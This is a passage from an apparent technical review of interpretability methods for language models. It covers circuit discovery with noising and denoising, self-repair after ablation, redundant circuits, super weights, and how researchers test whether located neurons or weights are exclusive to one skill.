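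Chen and colleagues checked this in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. An activation function $m$ receives their sum $x$. To make an OR gate, they set $m(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 with one or both heads on ($x = 1$ or $x = 2$) and 0 with neither. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives both heads a score of zero. The AND gate uses $m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which has a slope of 1 at $x = 2$, so EAP finds both heads.

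A learned mask, as in EdgePruning, gives every connection an adjustable weight and trains these weights to keep the circuit faithful and small. When inputs feed an OR gate, the circuit needs only one of them to be faithful. A second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful, so training drops one of them, and the weights' starting values determine which.

| Search | Intervention | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | Sum inputs found | Faithful | Complete on the removal test |
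|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | noising | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Linear estimation | noising | all | none | all | no | no |
| Learned mask | noising | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Greedy | denoising | some | all | all | no | yes |
| Linear estimation | denoising | none | all | all | no | no |
| Learned mask | denoising | some | all | all | no | yes |

These entries follow from the two corollaries and match the toy transformer results. They describe ideal gates, and a real model could behave differently.

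### Combining noising and denoising

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues propose intervening in both directions. In greedy search, they add the two changes in output and compare the total with the threshold. In linear estimation, they add the two gradient estimates. For learned masks, they train one mask in each direction and average the two, because training a single mask on both goals can make the gradients conflict. This roughly doubles the computation, which is still far less than testing every combination of connections would require.

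Comparing the two circuits also sorts the connections. Those that only noising finds are labelled AND, those that only denoising finds are labelled OR, and those that both find are labelled as sums. (Chen and colleagues hope to use the labels to judge whether circuits for different tasks can coexist.)

To check the labels, they took circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and removed either one or two randomly chosen connections into the same receiving component, repeating this 30 times per component. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For sums, removing two changed it considerably more. For OR gates, removing one had very little effect, but that result was nearly guaranteed, since they had labelled these connections OR because noising had not identified them. The AND result is better evidence, because the labelling did not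 require the second removal to have little further effect.

The functions of the connected heads offer a more independent check. In the circuit that ACDC found, AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. For example, induction heads need input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, as expected if their inputs are interchangeable. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers, however, contribute to the output additively.

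#### Completeness and variation between runs

The earlier comparison of equally large circuits covered the indirect-object, greater-than and syntactic agreement tasks. In the syntactic agreement task, the model should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". Removing the combined circuit caused the most extra damage for EAP, which fits the theory, since EAP with noising should miss every OR input.

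Chen and colleagues also ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed (the Hamming distance). The table shows how much the average distance fell on the indirect object task when they added denoising.

| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

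Two circuits of 5,000 connections can differ on at most 10,000, so even the largest reduction in the table is about 5% of the possible range. Lower variation is also weak evidence of completeness, though Chen and colleagues treat it as further support. EAP's circuits varied least of the three, although its noising version should be the least complete. A method that misses every OR input on every run will be very consistent. Averaging may also explain some of the reduction for EdgePruning, because the average of two masks tends to vary less than a single mask.

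#### Limits of the gate account

Adding denoising made ACDC and EdgePruning circuits only slightly more faithful, but it clearly helped EAP. Denoising alone produced less faithful circuits than either alternative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

The labels also depend on the relative size of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include many sum connections that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will mislabel them as AND. The method will mislabel sums as OR if the denoising circuit is much larger. The team kept a noising circuit at 100 connections, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found that their measure of mislabelling was acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so they matched the sizes in all their experiments.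 But if both circuits have the same number of connections and share the sums, the numbers left over for AND and OR must be equal too. The method therefore can't establish how common redundant inputs are in a model.

Real components may not behave like gates. Activations are continuous, and an input can matter a little or only above some level. None of the three gates describes an input that blocks another. The most serious gap is dormant backups, which stay nearly inactive until something else fails. Denoising can find both inputs of an OR gate because both are active in the normal run. Noising a dormant backup has little effect, though, and denoising it only copies its low normal activation into the corrupted run. So neither intervention finds it, even when their results are added.

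### Self-repair after an ablation

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are partly redundant paths, since they contribute only slightly until the main name mover heads are removed. Other researchers have found similar compensation, often called self-repair, in much larger models and on other text.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls after the ablation, including the effect of any resulting changes in later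 layers.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After an ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP layers normally lowered the score of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was missing. In the middle layers, these two reactions restored about 70% of the lost score. The relation between direct effect and compensation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

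Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 developed backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so self-repair does not require dropout.

Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads. They ran their main experiment on a million tokens of ordinary training text in Pythia-1B and repeated it in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

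Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied so much from token to token that, for some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the damage from removing the head. Sometimes removing a head improved the model's performance.

#### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then with nothing else reacting

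$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution. They estimate that LayerNorm makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as rough because the measurements are so noisy. No backup component produces this part of the compensation, so a search for the missing piece of the circuit would find nothing.

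Another part comes from identifiable components. Some MLP neurons lower the score that an earlier head has raised, and they lower it less once the head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A set that included all of them would be much larger than the circuit for any single prompt.

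Rushing and Nanda do not think this ruins circuit discovery. Researchers only have to decide whether a component matters, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that underestimating them by a fraction won't change the decision. This is reasonable for ordinary text. However, they warn that repair can be nearly complete on narrow distributions, and researchers typically look for circuits on narrow tasks. One such task is indirect object identification, where removing all three name movers barely lowered the score.

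They also note that the backup name movers themselves copy names on more general text. So whether a head counts as a backup depends on the inputs, and a set that is complete for one template may omit heads that do the same job on other text.

#### Switches or counterweights

A more recent account disputes that the compensating components switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four instruction-tuned models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of ablating these neurons outright, the team varied their signal by degrees. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value it would take on the opposite statement, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the correct verdict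 and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The measured responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that activates only after a failure would stay flat as $\lambda$ fell and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of those, the slope was negative, so the unit's contribution rose steadily as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the response at intermediate settings fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads in the indirect object circuit that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

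If this is right, much of what looks like a backup mechanism is already active in the normal run, where it suppresses the main signal. Such components belong in a complete set, but they often lower the task score, so a search that rewards high scores will tend to leave them out.

The team chose the 81 units because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general. The relationship is linear only within the normal range of activations, and a few intermediate settings cannot rule out some other smooth curve. The team attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to renormalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures come from different interventions. Shifting the signal of one or two neurons probably changes the size of the residual stream less than replacing a head's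 entire output.

Components also oppose each other when a model processes ordinary text without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (zero means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). Removing a layer from such a model also removes the reason for part of the next layer's output. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backups in that model's indirect object circuit.

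*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that self-repair in a vision model depended on what the ablated block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance. Ablations push a model into unusual states, so self-repair could have been a reaction to any large disturbance. The paper therefore compared ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. Whether self-repair in language models also depends on the block's computation is an open question.

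### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also means that a task often has more than one faithful circuit. Each two-input OR gate doubles the number of smallest faithful circuits, so ten independent gates would give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Two research teams could then find different circuits for the same task, each sufficient but incomplete.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible circuits in networks small enough to list them all. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

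The 85 circuits must overlap heavily, because the network has only 18 connections and adding a harmless one to a working circuit yields another, so they are not 85 separate mechanisms. Still, when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The count fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues caution that language models differ greatly from these networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

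*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the gate account, also looked for redundant paths in GPT-2. The team learned a mask for the indirect object task, then learned a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The circuit each mask selected had to perform the task with everything else set to zero.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
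|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, about twice as many as chance would produce. As the team repeated the procedure to get 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They found a circuit of three connections, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that the task has no indispensable core and that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backups that respond to damage.

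The finding is a strong argument against uniqueness, but the table makes the second conclusion puzzling. Circuit B performs perfectly on its own, and removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance. If A and B were parallel routes joined by an OR gate, B should have taken over. The 96 shared connections might be essential to both, or B might work only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains the low accuracy in the last row. Accuracy here measures only which of two names scores higher, and training a mask over more than 30,000 connections may produce a circuit that gets this right even if the model doesn't rely on it. In any case, both circuits pass the removal test while omitting most of each other's connections, so it can't be true both that the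 model uses every sufficient circuit and that every circuit whose removal breaks the task is complete.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports evidence against backups in four models. After locating a circuit for the distinction between living and non-living things, the researchers deleted its connections from the graph and ran the same gradient-based search on what remained. The new circuits had a faithfulness near zero in all four. The researchers note that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections or appeared only with a different dataset or objective.

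The design can detect a second route that is separate from start to finish. Like the removal test, though, it can't detect backups that depend on earlier steps of the main route, as the backup name movers seem to. To find those, researchers would have to delete only the last steps of the main route and search again.

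## What exclusiveness requires and how it is tested

GPT-2 has many circuits that can do the indirect object task, so none of them is unique. This doesn't show whether any of them is exclusive, meaning that it serves no other skill. Either property can hold without the other. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both respond to "The capital of France is", either one is enough to produce "Paris", and neither affects anything else. Neuron 1 is exclusive to this fact but not unique, since neuron 2 can also produce the answer. Now suppose neuron 3 is the only neuron that makes the model close an open bracket, and it also makes the model close quotation marks. Neuron 3 is unique for closing brackets but not exclusive to that skill.

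Researchers test uniqueness by trying other parameter sets on the same task, as in the editing study by Hase and colleagues, and exclusiveness by trying the same set on other tasks. The two failures also have different practical consequences. Deleting neuron 1 harms nothing but fails to remove the fact. Deleting neuron 3 does remove the skill, but it also disrupts the model's use of quotation marks.

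### Control tasks and random sets

The basic test of exclusiveness removes the located set and compares the damage to the target skill with the damage to control tasks, which are tasks the set is not supposed to serve. Raw drops in accuracy can mislead here, because a test with two possible answers rarely falls far below 50%. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance performance that the removal destroys:

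$$L_t(S) = \frac{F_t(M) - F_t(M \setminus S)}{F_t(M) - c_t}$$

$F_t$ is the score on task $t$, $M$ is the model, $S$ is the located set and $c_t$ is the score expected from guessing. A random-set control repeats the measurement with randomly chosen sets of the same number of components. If $S$ is exclusive, it should cause far more damage than the random sets on the target task and no more than they do on any control task.

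The following numbers are invented. A team locates 500 neurons for addition, removes them and measures accuracy in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Intact model | Located set removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (target) | 0 | 90 | 36 | 63 |
| Sentiment, two answers (control) | 50 | 90 | 66 | 80 |
| Capital cities (control) | 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Addition and sentiment both lost 60% of the performance they had to lose. Addition fell by 54 points and sentiment by only 24, but sentiment had only 40 points to lose. Capital cities lost 50%. The random sets destroyed 30% of the performance on addition and 25% on each control, so a random set of 500 neurons would have caused about half of the damage. The excess over random is 30 percentage points for addition, 35 for sentiment and 25 for capital cities. These neurons matter more than average for every task the team measured,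 and the results don't show that they are specific to addition.

A located set can easily pass a random-set control without being exclusive. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 "key neurons" for grammar, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with about 3.6% for equally many random neurons in the same layers. Chance selection can't explain this difference. But the category would also change very often if the model had been reduced to gibberish, so the comparison alone can't establish that the neurons are specialised for grammar.

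The random set must also consist of the same kind of component as the localized set. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) ablated units that its localization method had linked to grammar. When the units were hidden states (the vectors that layers pass on), accuracy dropped, but ablating random hidden states lowered it by nearly the same amount. Ablating random units in the attention and MLP parts lowered accuracy by less than 1%. If those units had been the baseline for hidden states, the localized hidden states would have seemed especially important for grammar. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a second baseline, the units that were least active during the task, to test whether high activity indicates importance.

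### Outlier weights and neurons

Removing some parameters damages nearly every skill. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they instead kept this "super weight" and removed the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some of them larger than the super weight, average accuracy was still 69.2%.

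The table gives four of their seven benchmarks. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Intact | Without the weight | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.5 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 99% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.6 | 39.4 | 55.2 | 79% |
| WinoGrande (what an ambiguous sentence refers to) | 70.0 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 69% |
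| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 78.7 | 59.9 | 18.8 | 65% |

The damage looks far more general in the last column than in the raw scores. A researcher who tested only SciQ could report having found a weight for scientific knowledge. Comparing raw points with WinoGrande as a control would seem to confirm this, because the loss is 55 points on SciQ and 14 on WinoGrande.

The super weight sits in the $W_{down}$ matrix of an early MLP layer. It multiplies an already unusually large activation, and the resulting large activation enters the residual stream and stays the same size through the later layers. Removing the weight shrinks the resulting activation by 75%, and the model then gives too much probability to common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues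 removed the weight but restored the large activation, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so losing the activation accounts for roughly two fifths of the damage.

Removing whole neurons can have the same effect. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that removing a particular set of 3 to 45 neurons made each of 21 models nearly useless at predicting text. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, scores fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered code, mathematics, factual questions and other skills. A test that used only one of these benchmarks as its target would have shown the largest possible drop without revealing that the other skills were lost too.

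In Llama-3.2-1B, the critical set has four neurons. Removing any three of them raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18 to at most 25, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Comparing a located set with random sets therefore does little to guard against outliers. A random 1% of neurons would include all four about once in 100 million draws, while a localization method that favours large activations could select all four every time. Removing the located set would then do far more damage than removing the random sets because of these four neurons.

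Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not merely outliers with extreme activations, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors but not outliers, since an extreme activation stays extreme at higher precision. Their method also favours neurons with large activations, because it ranks neurons by how much noise in the input changes their activations, without dividing by the activations' usual size.

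Discarding the largest weights before the test would not solve the problem. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues published. In five other models they chose the two largest weights by magnitude, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. They take this as a sign that the phenomenon is not universal, but it is at least as likely that magnitude is the wrong way to find such weights, since Yu and colleagues locate them by spikes in the activations. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a related pattern in models that send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts, where a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in the computation.

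#### The critique of "language networks"

Hanna and colleagues apply this concern to claims that language models contain a language network, a region devoted to language like the one that many neuroscientists describe in the human brain. For example, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a "core linguistic region" of parameters and show that setting them to zero harms the model's abilities in many languages. Hanna and colleagues object that nobody checked whether the harm was limited to language, so the region might be crucial for everything the model does.

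A second claim comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), who borrowed a procedure from brain imaging. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that zeroing these neurons harmed the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that merely storing these values imprecisely is disastrous. A search based on activation differences is prone to select such neurons. To use invented numbers, an outlier that goes from 20 to 21 changes by more than an ordinary neuron that goes from 1.0 to 1.3, even though its relative change is only 5%, compared with 30% for the ordinary neuron.

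This objection is strongest against rankings by raw difference, because a ranking by statistical significance divides each difference by the neuron's own variability, which removes the advantage of size. Hanna and colleagues argue that outliers would explain the published results equally well, and only control tasks unrelated to language could distinguish the two explanations. They do not show that the selected neurons are outliers.

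### Double dissociation

Damage to a parameter set may seem to harm one skill selectively only because that skill is fragile. If almost any disturbance breaks multi-step arithmetic but few break sentiment analysis, many sets will seem specific to arithmetic. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries and address it with double dissociation. Applied to parameter sets, this requires that damage to set A harm skill A but spare skill B, and that damage to set B do the reverse. The fragility of one skill can't explain both results, and neither can an outlier that harms every skill when damaged.

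*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) comes close to this pattern in an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one word at a time. The paper identified nine "controller" units and ten "integrator" units, and compared removing them with removing the same number of random units from the same layer.

| Units removed | Damage to predictions over all words | Damage to the last word of a sentence |
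|---|---|---|
| Controllers | more than random | less than random |
| Integrators | less than random | more than random |

The integrators apparently carry information over long distances, which matters most at the end of a sentence. But their extra damage there was small, about a third of a standard deviation, and the paper calls the analysis preliminary. The two measures also don't test separate skills, because the total includes the last words of sentences.

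A double dissociation only separates two skills from each other, so set A could still serve a third, untested skill. With more tasks, the test can be extended to a table with one row per located set and one column per skill, in which heavy damage appears only on the diagonal. Panigrahi and colleagues built a table with this layout for their grafted regions, but they recorded what each region added to a pre-trained model, not what its removal destroyed.

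### Overlap between circuits for different tasks

Researchers can also test exclusiveness without removing anything, by locating sets for several tasks and counting the parts they share. Hanna and colleagues did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their ten tasks were formal, meaning they concerned the correct form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five were functional, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. If language models had a separate network for linguistic form, the sets for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with those for functional tasks.

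The circuit for each task was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The ranking used the absolute size of each connection's estimated effect, so that the circuits would also include connections that work against the right answer. Average circuit sizes ranged from 0.71% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects. The measure of overlap was intersection over union (IoU), the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

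The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. By this measure, the formal circuits do not form a common network. Some related tasks overlapped more: the overlap was 0.43 between naming a country's capital and naming the country of a capital, and averaged 0.27 among three tasks that involve keeping track of a situation.

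These low values are still far above chance. Two random circuits that each contained 2% of the connections would have an expected IoU of about 0.01, and nearly all the measured overlaps were statistically significant against a random baseline of this kind. If two circuits of equal size have an IoU of 0.11, each shares about a fifth of its connections with the other.

IoU is also a poor measure of exclusiveness when the circuits differ in size. If the subject-verb circuit lay entirely inside the circuit for coloured objects, the IoU would be only 0.24, even though no part of the smaller circuit would be exclusive to its task. Hanna and colleagues therefore also computed what fraction of each circuit appears in each of the others. Most of the other circuits contained a large part of the small circuits for subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns.

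Their third measure, cross-task faithfulness, is how well one task's circuit performs another task with the rest of the model corrupted. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the whole model and 0 if it matches the fully corrupted one. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The division was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of connections. They conclude that formal and functional mechanisms may be partly separate in what they can do, even though formal tasks have no shared region.

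However, a low cross-task score is weak evidence of exclusiveness. A circuit may contain a part that is necessary for another task and still fail that task because it lacks the other parts. The direct test would be to remove one task's circuit and measure the damage to another task, but none of the three measures involves this.

### How much sharing to allow

All the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found included every MLP layer in the model. Most of the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP to another, and they spanned the whole depth of the network. Excluding this shared "MLP backbone" cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. Unfreezing every component in such a circuit would therefore make all the MLP weights trainable, whatever the task. Smaller units might separate the skills better.

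A complete set for any language skill must include the common backbone, the parts that process language in general. Those parts also serve other skills, so no set can be both complete and exclusive in the literal sense. Brain imaging avoids this conflict by subtracting one response from another. The regions needed for reading respond to both sentences and non-words, so they cancel out when researchers compare the two. A circuit, by contrast, must run from the input to the output, so it includes the backbone. A weaker but more reasonable test is whether the parts *beyond* the backbone are exclusive, but those parts alone do not fully account for the skill.

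The result of an exclusiveness test can also depend on how closely the control skill is related to the target skill. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Ablating the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered performance on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. The paper also found that different types of agreement share units. Units found for subject-verb agreement would therefore probably fail a test that used another type of agreement as the control, but they might pass one that used arithmetic. Both results would be consistent with units that serve agreement in general, so the mistake may be that the skill was named too narrowly, not that the wrong units were chosen.

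The controls also have to be sensitive enough to detect damage. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can barely predict text can still pick the most likely of four given answers. Perplexity on ordinary text is a better check for general damage, but it averages over so many words that it can hide the loss of a rare skill.

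A single control task refutes a claim of exclusiveness if removing the localized parameters harms it clearly more than removing random ones does. No finite list of unharmed tasks can prove the claim, so its strength depends on which tasks were tested. Someone who plans to edit a model's addition neurons needs subtraction as a control task, because the edit should leave it intact. For someone testing whether the model has a region for arithmetic, damage to subtraction is expected if the hypothesis is true.

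## Evidence that located sets serve unrelated behaviour

Researchers have linked small sets of neurons or weights to memorised passages, facts, grammar, mathematics, social reasoning, safety and hallucination. Few of them fully tested exclusiveness, using both control tasks and random sets. Memorised text is the best-tested case, because a model's other memorised passages make natural controls.

### Memorised passages

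Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text almost word for word. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five methods for finding the neurons behind a single passage. Each method scores the MLP neurons and returns the same top percentage from every layer:

- Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the passage.
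- Activations ranks neurons by the size of what they add to the layer's output while the model reads the passage.
- Integrated gradients is the score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.
- Slimming learns a mask that keeps the passage predictable with as few neurons as possible.
- Hard Concrete learns a similar mask but pushes its values towards 0 or 1, so that training resembles switching neurons on and off.

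Nobody knows where a model has stored a passage from its original training, so the team first built a benchmark, INJ, for which they did know the location. They took 156 sentences that the models had not seen, each defining something that became widely known in 2021. For each sentence, they chose 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random and fine-tuned only those neurons' rows of $W_{down}$ until the model had memorised the sentence. Then they counted how many of the chosen neurons each method recovered.

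Every method did far better than chance, and Hard Concrete did best overall. When the team changed 0.1% of the neurons and let Hard Concrete select 0.5%, it recovered 68% to 94% of the changed neurons, depending on the model. A random selection would recover 0.5% of them. The four models ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

This score, recall, falls when the method misses neurons but not when it returns superfluous ones, which matter more for exclusiveness. But when the returned and changed sets are the same size, recall equals the share of returned neurons that are correct. In Pythia-6.9B that share was 46% for the smaller sets and 37% for the larger ones, so more than half of the located neurons were ones that fine-tuning had not changed. Some of these may still help to produce the sentence. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changed neurons may contribute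 nothing.

INJ includes no control passages, so it doesn't test exclusiveness. Even a perfect score would not imply that the located neurons serve only the injected sentence, because a neuron picked at random from a trained model presumably had some function already, and storing a new sentence there gives it a second one.

#### Erasing one passage and checking the others

The second benchmark, DEL, uses passages that the models memorised during training. The team collected 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. For Pythia, they chose passages that the model could continue for 48 tokens, nearly without error, after seeing the first 32. For each passage, the team located a set of neurons, held them at zero and measured accuracy on that passage and on all the others. They repeated this with random neurons.

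The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of the neurons in each layer switched off. Accuracy is the percentage of correct tokens and starts near 100. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Points lost on the target passage | Points lost on other memorised passages | Loss on others as a share of loss on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 | 25% |
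| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 | 23% |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 | 15% |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 | 30% |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 100% |

The located sets are clearly selective but far from exclusive. Switching off the Hard Concrete set damages its own passage about four times as much as the others, whereas switching off random neurons damages both equally. But switching off the Hard Concrete set also damages the other passages about 70 times as much as switching off random neurons does, and it raises perplexity on ordinary text by 0.52, compared with 0.02 for random neurons.

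Larger sets were less selective. When Hard Concrete returned only 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the target lost 29.2 points and the other passages lost 3.8, or 13% as much, compared with 25% for the larger set. The other two models showed the same trend, though GPT2-XL had much less spillover at both sizes (7% and 8%). Enlarging a set therefore made it more complete but less exclusive, and even the larger Hard Concrete sets left roughly 40% of the target's tokens correct.

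The damage in GPT2-XL was uneven. Switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote several of these literary works together, so the model may have learned them together. They leave open whether the methods are too imprecise to separate related passages or the model really uses common neurons for them. They also think it debatable whether a related passage should count as a control. Someone removing a private address would want to keep the Bible but might not mind losing other addresses.

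The team never switched off neurons in the lowest layer, because doing so harms memorised passages indiscriminately. This choice makes all the sets look more exclusive. In a separate experiment on GPT2-XL with integrated gradients, they switched off about 300 neurons in a single layer instead of spreading them over the 47 higher layers. This erased less of the target passage for every layer except the lowest, where it also badly damaged the other passages. So the text seems to be stored across many layers, and the parts of the lowest layer that matter for one passage matter for most of them.

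### Grammar in the knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues presented their neurons as a store of facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to a purely grammatical rule, that English requires "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They looked for neurons in BERT that raise the probability of the right word, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

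A "plural neuron" in BERT's tenth layer turned up in the search for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". A "singular neuron" one layer higher turned up for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". Neither turned up for combinations of the opposite grammatical number.

The team then held each neuron at zero and measured the probability of many other words that can precede a noun. Without the plural neuron, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely and most singular words became more likely, while words that can precede either singular or plural nouns mostly changed little. The search had used only four words, so this effect on other words is good evidence that the neuron is involved in grammatical number. These comparisons are controls, but the main experiments have no random-set control.

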